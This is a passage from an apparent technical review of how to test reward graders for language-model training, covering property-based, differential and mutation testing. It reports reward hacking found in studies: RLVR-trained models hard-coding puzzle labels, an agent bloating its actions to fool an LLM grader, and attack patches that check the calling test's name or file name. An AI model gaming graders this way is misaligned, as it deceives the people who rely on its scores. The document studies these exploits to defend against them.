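Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on training. Half of the prompts had no correct response in the whole group when judged by the rule-based checker, but only 35% had none when judged by the language models. Such groups provide no training signal, so the checker was wasting some of the hardest problems. They then trained a small model to recheck the answers that the checker rejected. Using it during training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Huang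 and colleagues gained a similar 2.3 points by adding a language model behind a rule-based checker. The added model can also accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how often theirs did.

Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had high precision on responses from a model that had not trained against them, which isn't evidence that the checkers are hard to exploit. Xin also submitted deliberately wrong answers, including reference answers with 1 added. The checker that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 accepted 16% of the answers with 1 added. It accepted none when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Honest attempts at a problem are seldom wrong by exactly one part in ten thousand, so testing a grader on a sample of them could easily miss this fault.

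### Isomorphic perturbation testing

A tester can also change the task and leave the response alone. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. A model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a short logic program that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound, a good answer is a program for the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual grader runs the program and checks only the labels, so it also accepts a program that just states that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound.

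Isomorphic perturbation testing renames the trains and cars and runs the same program again. The renamed task has the same logical structure, so a real rule must get the same verdict on both. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works, but the list of labels fails because it contains trains that no longer exist. Helff and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original task and fails the renamed one. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

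They gave each model 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved | Shortcuts on hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
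| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

None of the models without RLVR took a shortcut, even those that failed nearly all the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, but OLMo-3 32B, which had that training, never took a shortcut, and GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three-quarters of them. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between the two larger OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same training as OLMo-3 but with a longer period of reinforcement learning.

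Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence of the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and one with a grader that used the renamed tasks. With the usual grader, rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, only the reward on the original tasks kept rising, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming grader, there was almost no gap. So developers can sometimes remove the reward for an exploit by building the property that detects it into the grader.

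Renaming also catches lists disguised as rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions named individual cars. A search for bare lists of labels would have missed it. But renaming detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A program that listed the full description of every eastbound train, including the colour and length of each car, would pass both checks without containing a general rule.

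### Tests written by language models

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Maaz and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python module, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and reports failures that it classifies as real bugs. It produced 984 reports on 100 popular packages. The researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth, reviewed 50 of the remaining reports and judged 56% of those valid, at a cost of about $10 per valid bug. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

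Reviewing reports can't reveal which bugs the agent missed. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests did not catch these bugs, and ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them, much like the wrong rejection of 10/8 above. A model had to work out from the documentation which properties should hold, then write a generator that produced the rare failing inputs. When told to use Hypothesis, models found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but when the instructions asked only for a failing test, it tended to stop after exposing one bug. Different models missed different bugs, and all but two of the 365 were found reliably by at least one of the original eight models.

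Naziri and colleagues used newer models to run Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had made independently. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3 by October 2026, and had fixed 23 bugs. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which no crash detector would have detected. Specialised fuzzers reached more of the compilers' code and found more crashes there, but none of the crashes that the agent found. Property-based tests also complement hand-picked examples. When Tanaka and colleagues had a model write both kinds of test for 16 faulty programs, each kind caught 11 of them and the two together caught 13.

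Graders differ from the libraries and applications tested in these studies. In the study of ten programs, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation, but a grader's documentation may not specify which forms of an answer it accepts. The agent is also instructed to leave out some valid inputs rather than generate invalid ones. This avoids false alarms in a library, whose users are expected to follow rules about how to call it. A policy isn't bound by such rules, so pre(x) should hold for every response it could write.

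### Missing and mistaken properties

A property-based test checks only the properties that someone thought to specify. Naziri and colleagues illustrate this with a sorting function. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass even if the function drops some of the numbers. Catching that error requires a second test that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

The same thing can happen with the 5/4 checker. Suppose a developer repairs it to read every fraction in a response as a number and accept the response if any of them equals 5/4. The repaired checker refuses 5/40, accepts 10/8, and passes the Hypothesis test above for all 999,000 pairs of numbers. But it still accepts a response that lists every fraction from 1/4 to 20/4. The test misses this because its generator writes only one fraction per response. The irrelevant-text property would catch it, but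 only if the added text contained fractions.

The Gaia2 developers ran into a similar problem when they used an early version of their grader for training. An agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the language model inside the grader to accept wrong work. Altering the reference actions could have exposed this only if some alterations had inserted such code. The developers removed the exploit by adding a general style check.

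A mistaken property causes false alarms. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether LookupDict, a class in a popular networking library, behaves like an ordinary Python dictionary. It reported that the class doesn't, but the maintainer had never intended it to. The agent also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, which the maintainers said was intended for the older Julian calendar. Even people find such cases hard to judge, and the two researchers who first reviewed the agent's reports often disagreed (their kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

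A false alarm can lead a developer to make a grader worse by changing it to satisfy the property. The catalogue of wrong rejections by Xu and colleagues pairs 600/7 with 85.71, and 1.27% with 1.3%. These are reasonable answers to some questions, but the paired values aren't equal, so a grader needs a tolerance to accept them. One of Xin's checkers accepts 10,001 for 10,000 because of its tolerance. Even a property based on strict equality can require a grader to accept too much. The expression "3/4 + 1/2" equals 5/4, so a generator of equivalent forms could include it. The grader would then have to accept the question as its own answer, and a policy could get credit on every arithmetic problem by repeating the question.

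Xin guards against mistaken properties with a table of the kinds of rewrite each checker is supposed to handle. If a checker isn't supposed to extract answers from surrounding markup, Xin reports its refusals of such answers but doesn't count them as faults. This choice makes a large difference, since three of the checkers accepted between 0% and 75.1% of answers inside LaTeX's box command. Xin describes the assignments as judgement calls and published them so that others can dispute them. The assignments determine only whether a refusal counts as a bug in the checker. A policy whose correct answer is refused because of the box loses the reward either way, so whoever builds the training system still has to make sure another component removes the box.

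## What does disagreement between two graders show?

Property-based testing requires a written rule that correct verdicts obey. Differential testing uses a second program instead of the rule. The tester runs the same input through two implementations of the same task and inspects every case where the results differ. If one maths checker accepts a response and another rejects it, one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the answer to the problem.

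### Origins in compiler testing

McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after it had been used for several years on C compilers at the computer manufacturer Digital. Random programs are good at exposing bugs in compilers, which translate programs into machine code. But to find out what a random program should print, a person has to work through it step by step. McKeeman instead gave each program to several compilers and kept the program for inspection if their results differed.

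Strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman generated tests at seven levels of quality, up to complete programs that ran and printed their results. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another treated the constant 1.1 as false. A typical generated program was 500 to 600 lines long. To make it readable, a reducer deleted statements and simplified constants until only a few lines remained, often compiling the program 10,000 times. Most of the bugs were in the compilers that Digital was using only for comparison.

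In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) applied the method on a larger scale with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. If a program prints the same checksum when compiled with two of three compilers but a different one with the third, the third compiler probably has a bug. In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 > 255 evaluated to true.

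Adding Csmith's programs to the compilers' own test suites did not significantly increase code coverage, but the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed. Csmith's programs combined language features in unusual ways, and comparing the compilers' results revealed the errors.

Two compilers can also differ when both are right. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose between several behaviours. A program that depends on any of these has no single correct output. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to avoid generating such programs. McKeeman instead reran each suspicious program with added checks and discarded it if it had broken the standard. Comparing graders presents the same problem whenever the task doesn't settle which outputs are correct.

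### What a pair of verdicts implies

We can compare the 5/4 checker, which accepts any response containing the string "5/4", with a new one that accepts a response only if its last number equals 5/4.

| Response | String checker | Last-number checker | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 5/4." | accepts | accepts | yes |
| "The answer is 10/8." | rejects | accepts | yes |
| "The answer is 15/4." | accepts | rejects | no |
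| "The answer is 5/4, found in 2 steps." | accepts | rejects | yes |
| "The answer is 2, not 5/4." | accepts | accepts | no |

The checkers disagree about three of the five responses, and in each case one of them is wrong. The verdicts alone don't show which one. "15/4" and "5/4, found in 2 steps" produce the same pair of verdicts, but the string checker is wrong about the first and the last-number checker is wrong about the second. Both checkers give the same wrong verdict on "2, not 5/4", so a differential test misses the error.

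A little algebra shows how much a disagreement rate can reveal. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of outputs that the two graders misjudge, and b the share that both misjudge. If every verdict is 0 or 1 and every output is definitely correct or incorrect, the graders disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

The rate at which two graders disagree gives a lower bound on their errors but no upper bound. If they disagree about 10% of outputs, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is wrong at least 5% of the time. If they never disagree, they are wrong about the same outputs, and their shared error rate could be zero or any other value.

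When two pass/fail graders both misjudge an output, they always agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Shared errors are easier to detect in compilers, since two compilers that both mistranslate a program will usually produce different wrong checksums. If the graders give scores, the tester can start with the largest gaps between them and use extreme value statistics to estimate how much larger a gap further searching might find.

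To decide which grader is wrong, a tester can add a third and take a vote. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result, but a majority of graders can be wrong if they share a flaw. If two of the three search for the string "5/4", the majority will accept the wrong answer 15/4. Sometimes the tester already knows the right verdict, for example because a fuzzer made the response wrong on purpose, or can compare the response with a reference solution, such as a known fix when the response is a patch. Otherwise a person has to read the response. With two good graders, few responses need reading because the graders agree on nearly all of them.

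### Ray's comparison of weak and strict graders

Ray applied differential testing to graders for three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, tool calls (scheduling an event, sending an email or running a search) and short Python functions such as reversing a string. For each, Ray wrote a weak grader with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them. The procedure has five stages:

1. Define some tasks with their correct answers.
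2. Generate outputs by applying known kinds of mutation, and label each output as correct or wrong.
3. Run the weak and the strict grader on every output.
4. Save one record for each verdict.
5. Compute all results from the saved records.

The bugs are mistakes that a developer could easily make in a short grader:

| Task | Weak grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | takes the first number anywhere in the response | reads only the marked final answer |
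| Maths | accepts an answer with no marker | requires "Final answer:" or a LaTeX box |
| Maths | ignores contradictory final answers | rejects them |
| Maths | accepts nearby wrong values | has a tight tolerance |
| Tool calls | checks only that the required fields exist | also checks the tool's name and the values |
| Tool calls | ignores extra fields | rejects them |
| Tool calls | keeps one value when a key appears twice | detects the duplicate |
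| Tool calls | extracts a JSON object from surrounding text | requires the object alone |
| Code | runs only the visible tests | also runs hidden tests |
| Code | accepts a program that prints the expected text | requires the function to return the value |
| Code | has no time limit | stops the program after a set time |

Ray repeated the comparison with ten random seeds, each of which drew a different sample from a fixed pool of outputs. These are the average rates of wrong acceptance:

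| Task | Wrong outputs per run | Correct outputs per run | Weak grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 80 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% | 0% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the weak graders extend less than two percentage points either way. They are narrow partly because all ten samples came from the same pool, so they don't indicate how the rates would change with outputs from another source.

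The 0% scores are weak evidence that a grader is good, because all the tool calls and programs in this comparison were wrong and a grader that rejected everything would have scored the same. Ray ran a separate test, modelled on the HumanEval programming problems, with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones. The weak grader accepted all 20, while the strict grader accepted only the 4 correct ones. That is encouraging, but four correct programs are too few to establish how often the strict grader rejects good work.

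Ray also added the strict grader's checks to the weak one in stages and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

| Task | Wrong acceptances as checks accumulate |
|---|---|
| Maths (of 120) | first number 100 → final-answer marker 28 → contradictions 28 → tight tolerance 0 |
| Tool calls (of 500) | required fields 437 → tool name 374 → values 187 → extra fields 124 → duplicate keys 62 → JSON object alone 0 |
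| Code (of 100) | printed text accepted 55 → returned value 26 → hidden tests 0 → function name 0 → time limit 0 |

The number of wrong acceptances each check removes depends on the order in which the checks are added. Requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the maths grader's 100 wrong acceptances, so it seems the best choice for a developer with time for only one fix. But the contradiction check, which removed none once the marker check was in place, might have removed many if it had come first. The time limit could not have reduced the count because hidden tests had already brought it to zero.

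The tool-call rates also depend heavily on the fuzzer. Each check removed either about 62 calls, which is an eighth of 500, or about three times that many. Ray lists eight kinds of mutation for tool calls, so each check seems to have removed one or more whole kinds. The weak grader's initial rate of 87% would then mean that it missed roughly seven of the eight kinds. The same grader would have scored much better against a fuzzer that produced mostly calls with missing fields.

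### Searching for reward with a weak grader

Ray's search over a fixed pool of response templates did almost as well on maths as on tool calls. It found an exploit in the weak maths grader within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and every trial on both tasks succeeded within four queries. No trial found an exploit in the strict graders at any query limit Ray tested.

In two further experiments, the search learned from its rewards. One kept the templates that scored well and mutated them. The other used a very small version of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable number for each template instead of a neural network. Ray measured the reward-correctness gap, which is the average reward minus the share of outputs that the strict grader accepted.

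| Search and task | Reward from weak grader | Of those outputs, strict grader accepts | Strict grader accepts when it gives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, maths | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| Template search, tool calls | 100% | 15% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, maths | 97% | 17% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, tool calls | 100% | 18% | 92% |

With the weak graders, the gap was between 80 and 85 points. With the strict graders, it was necessarily zero because the same grader supplied both the reward and the measure of correctness, so the gap could not reveal any mistakes that grader made. The last two columns are more informative, because they show that the same searches found mostly acceptable outputs when the reward depended on them, and few when it did not.

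Ray concludes that optimisation amplifies a grader's defects. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because their figures come from the final round and don't show where the searches began. A grader that accepts nearly everything does little to steer a search toward correct outputs, so the search can end with a low share of them even if it never moves toward wrong ones. Ray also says that the figures are not estimates of exploit rates in the training of a real language model.

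The whole design is similarly limited because Ray planted the bugs, wrote the mutations that trigger them, and wrote the strict grader that fixes them. The near-perfect separation between the graders shows that the procedure can find known kinds of faults using only an ordinary computer. It doesn't show how often real graders contain such faults, or whether the procedure would find a fault nobody had thought of. Any misunderstanding of the task would probably have ended up in the labels and both graders.

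### Real validators and the cost of strictness

Ray also ran three existing open-source validators on some of the generated outputs. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library that Xin audited, accepted all 40 correct maths responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten came from one kind of mutation, which gives the correct value in ordinary prose but never marks a final answer. "Adding the two fractions gives 5/4" would be an example. Ray's strict grader counts these responses as wrong because it requires a marker, but Ray describes the result as a mismatch between the answer formats that the two graders accept. A developer who wants the right number in any form could fairly reply that the strict grader is at fault. This was the only disagreement that Ray found with a real grader, and which grader is right depends on how the task is defined.

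Another checker, which uses the Python algebra library SymPy, rejected those ten responses. It accepted 40 of the 100 responses, compared with 50 for Math-Verify, and parsed 76, compared with 90. Ray presents these two drops as a drawback of strictness. Because a checker can lower its rate of wrong acceptance by parsing fewer kinds of response, Ray recommends always reporting that rate together with the acceptance and parsing figures.

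The warning is sound, though no correct answers were lost in this replay. The SymPy checker accepted all 40 correct responses. Ray counts as wrong the ten responses that were no longer accepted, as well as those the checker failed to parse. Losses appear when a policy writes a correct answer in a form that the generator never produced, as happened with the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested.

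The third validator, jsonschema, could not parse any of its 80 wrong tool calls. In a differential test it would agree with the strict grader on all of them, but the agreement would be uninformative because none of the calls parsed. To expose such cases, Ray suggests separate counts for calls that fail to parse, calls that parse but break the schema, calls with the wrong content, and calls that the validator accepts.

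Differential testing can also show what a fix to a grader breaks. McKeeman proposed comparing an old compiler with its replacement and flagging every changed result, right or wrong. A developer who hardens a grader can do the same with stored responses from earlier training. Suppose the 5/4 checker now requires the words "Final answer:" before the fraction. Each response whose verdict changes from 1 to 0 is either one that the checker used to accept wrongly or a correct answer that it now rejects. Reading a sample of these responses shows roughly how many are of each kind. The same comparison works for a fix that makes a checker more lenient, where verdicts change from 0 to 1.

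### Errors that both graders share

A differential test cannot detect a mistake that both graders make. Shared code is an obvious source of such mistakes. For instance, if a tool call contains the key "date" twice, Python's standard JSON parser keeps only the second value. Two graders that use this parser will both miss the first date, even if the rest of their code is different.

Graders with no code in common can still make the same errors. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a method for building reliable systems. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Some advocates also argued for testing the versions against one another and treating their output as correct whenever they agreed. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

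In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the 241 yes-or-no results from each run with those of a heavily tested reference program.

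Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two angles for which they do. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities.

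Two programs can fail on the same input without containing the same fault. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults that caused simultaneous failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and different programmers got them wrong in different ways. This problem is worse for graders than for the students' programs, because any two wrong verdicts on the same output always match.

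Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the effect with a model that Eckhardt and Lee had published in 1985. Applied to graders, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written grader misjudges output x. Suppose two developers work with no contact at all, so that for any particular x their mistakes are independent and the probability that both graders are wrong is θ(x)². Averaged over all outputs, the probability that both are wrong is

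E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every output is equally hard to judge.

Suppose that two graders, developed independently, are each wrong about 1% of outputs on average. If all outputs are equally hard, both graders are wrong about 0.01² of them, or one in 10,000. Suppose instead that 98% of outputs are so easy that neither grader misjudges them, and each grader has a 50% chance of misjudging each of the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but both graders are now wrong about 0.02 × 0.5² of outputs, or one in 200, which is 50 times as many. The graders would disagree on 1% of outputs, so the tester would see only two-thirds of the outputs that at least one grader misjudges.

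Language models make it easy to produce a second grader, but the programs they write share errors too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 23 models working in five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further tests. The other 21 had 429 simultaneous failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

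The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous if the points lie almost on a straight line, even though the smallest circle containing them is then only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Using a different programming language did little to prevent such errors. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

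They trace other shared failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways to measure an angle that give different results after rounding. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, did not believe that any of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification. The Shape of Code says that people often blame a shared specification for common mistakes, but it reports no known published study on the question. Two graders usually work from the same task description, so any ambiguity in it could mislead both.

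### Whether a second grader is still worth having

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second program without eliminating it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations that assume failures are independent overstate the reliability of N-version programming. In their experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. In a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, failures were again not independent, but voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* concludes that several diverse versions are more reliable than one good one, and cost-effective in the long run.

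The average benefit of voting can be misleading. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in the original experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. In the repetition by Ron and colleagues, voting reduced the mean number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the mean for the other 47 programs is about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs make the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

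Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they contrast this with Knight and Leveson's result. They hypothesize that most compiler bugs arise in the stages that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ a great deal between compilers. The checksums probably helped too, because two independent faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

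This suggests choosing a second grader that works differently from the first, not just one written by someone else. Littlewood and colleagues extend the model to two programs built with different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. If the outputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. For the question about 3/4 + 1/2, a checker that parses the final answer may fail on unusual notation that a person or a language model would read without trouble. For a flight-booking agent, one grader could read the agent's messages and another could query the reservation database. A second parser in another programming language offers much less protection, as the circle mistake shows.

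## How often do test suites accept wrong programs?

A test suite used as a grader takes programs as input, so a tester needs wrong programs to check whether the suite accepts any. Small changes to a correct program are a good source, because the changed program often runs and is nearly right.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers have used mutation testing to measure the quality of test suites since the 1970s. A tool makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. The tests kill the mutant if at least one fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

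Take a function for leap years:

```
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the suite checks three years, 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes).

| Change to the function | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes | passes |
| `or` becomes `and` | no | no | no | killed |
| `!= 0` becomes `!= 1` | no | yes | yes | survives, and is wrong about 1900 |
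| the first `== 0` becomes `<= 0` | no | yes | yes | survives, and is correct |

A multiple of 4 never leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100, so the mutant with `!= 1` treats every multiple of 4 as a leap year. The suite accepts this wrong program, but adding a test for 1900 kills it. Line coverage would not have revealed the gap, because each of the three tests executes the function's only line.

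The mutant with `<= 0` survives for a different reason. A remainder in Python is never negative when the divisor is positive, so this mutant behaves exactly like the original and no test can kill it. No general procedure can identify such equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5–20% of all mutants, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants before blaming the tests.

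Most mutants made by fixed rules are easy to kill. Kiele and colleagues compared a rule-based tool with five language models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. The original suites average 7.7 tests per problem for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. These are the shares of mutants that passed the original tests but failed a much larger suite:

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
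|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language models that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that saw the tests and had to get past them | 87.7% | 79.1% |

The tests were the same in all three cases, so how often a suite accepts wrong programs depends heavily on where those programs come from. A figure that doesn't give their source is hard to interpret. A policy in training doesn't normally see the tests but learns from their results, so none of these three sources closely matches it.

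### How EvalPlus generates tests

The larger suites come from EvalPlus, a system that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* It extends a benchmark's tests in four steps:

1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and ask for difficult new ones. This gives about 30 seeds per problem.
2. Mutate the seeds according to their type. An integer goes up or down by 1, a list loses or repeats an item, and a string loses or repeats a piece.
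3. Discard inputs that the problem doesn't allow. For 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions, such as n > 0, for this purpose.
4. Run the submitted program and the reference solution on every remaining input. If their outputs differ, reject the program.

The last step is differential testing, but it compares two programs that solve the task, where the previous section compared two graders.

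EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong. In one typical failure, ChatGPT's program was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but it converted the sorted result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python happens to list a set containing 2, 3 and 4 in order, so the program passed the original tests, but it lists 1, 6 and 8 as 8, 1, 6. The extra tests also put two open models ahead of ChatGPT, though neither had scored better than it on the original tests.

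All of this depends on the reference solution being right, and in HumanEval it often wasn't. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective reference solutions, or 11% of the total. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The function for validating dates contained this condition for rejecting a date:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

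Python applies "and" before "or", so the function rejected the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. If EvalPlus had used this function as its reference, it would have marked every correct program wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 solutions and found the defects by comparing the new versions with the old. This check would miss any mistake that appeared in both versions.

### Coverage and mutation score as measures of a suite

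Running 764 tests is slow, so Liu and colleagues also looked for small subsets that would do the same job. Their results give an unusually direct comparison of three ways to judge tests. With subsets of 11 to 14 tests per problem, GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Tests used | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 88.4% |
| Subset that preserves branch coverage | 86.0% |
| Subset that kills the same mutants | 82.9% |
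| Subset that rejects the same wrong solutions from other models | 78.7% |
| All tests | 76.2% |

Tests chosen to preserve coverage reproduced only a fifth of the drop from 88.4% to 76.2%, and tests chosen to preserve the mutation score reproduced less than half. Wrong programs written by other models were the best guide for choosing tests by a wide margin, so developers have good reason to store the wrong solutions submitted to their graders.

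Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They collected 73,785 faulty programs that five language models had written for four benchmarks. They dropped the faults that at least a quarter of the available tests exposed, then kept the hardest remaining one for each model and task, which left 6,066. Language models wrote tests for these programs, and the researchers used those tests to build suites that reached the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

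The suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, meaning that at least one input made the faulty program give a different output from the correct one. But the tests flagged only about 1–2% of the faults. The models had seen the faulty program while writing the tests, and tended to record its wrong output as the expected one. Giving them only the task description improved detection by 6.6% on average. The 32–39% figures matter more for a grader that takes its expected outputs from a correct reference solution, because it would flag every fault that its inputs trigger. Even then, a suite with the best coverage available would miss most of the hard faults.

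### Comparing patches by execution

HumanEval's problems are single functions. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for larger changes, consists of 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to write a patch. The grader applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both times. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

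Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tested patches that SWE-bench's grader had accepted from three coding tools. The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests that would pass with either the tool's patch or the developers' fix and fail with the other. These tests showed that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix.

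One issue concerned the algebra library SymPy, which wrongly reported "imaginary coordinates" and refused to create a point under a certain setting. One tool's patch turned off the check whenever that setting was active. The patch removed the error and passed the tests, but the library then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers had repaired the check instead, and a test that tried to create a point with imaginary coordinates distinguished the two patches.

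### Attacking the tests on purpose

Wang and colleagues studied patches from tools that were trying to solve the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked how many tasks would accept a patch designed to pass without solving the issue. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, could propose up to three patches for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It received the issue, the tests that the fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the one thing it must not submit.

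A patch that passes might still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference:

1. Compare the text of the two patches, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the patch is no exploit.
2. Otherwise, have a language model write a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and mark the inputs that the issue describes.
3. Run the script twice with the reference fix, and drop any input whose result varies between the runs.
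4. Run it with the attacker's patch. If any result differs, count the task as hackable.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt of the fix and three times without it. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a differing patch | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
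| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the exploits were blatant. One patch searched the call stack for the names of two tests and behaved correctly only when called from them. Another set the security options for a database connection only if the file name matched the one used in the test. A third returned the string "memoryview" whatever data it received.

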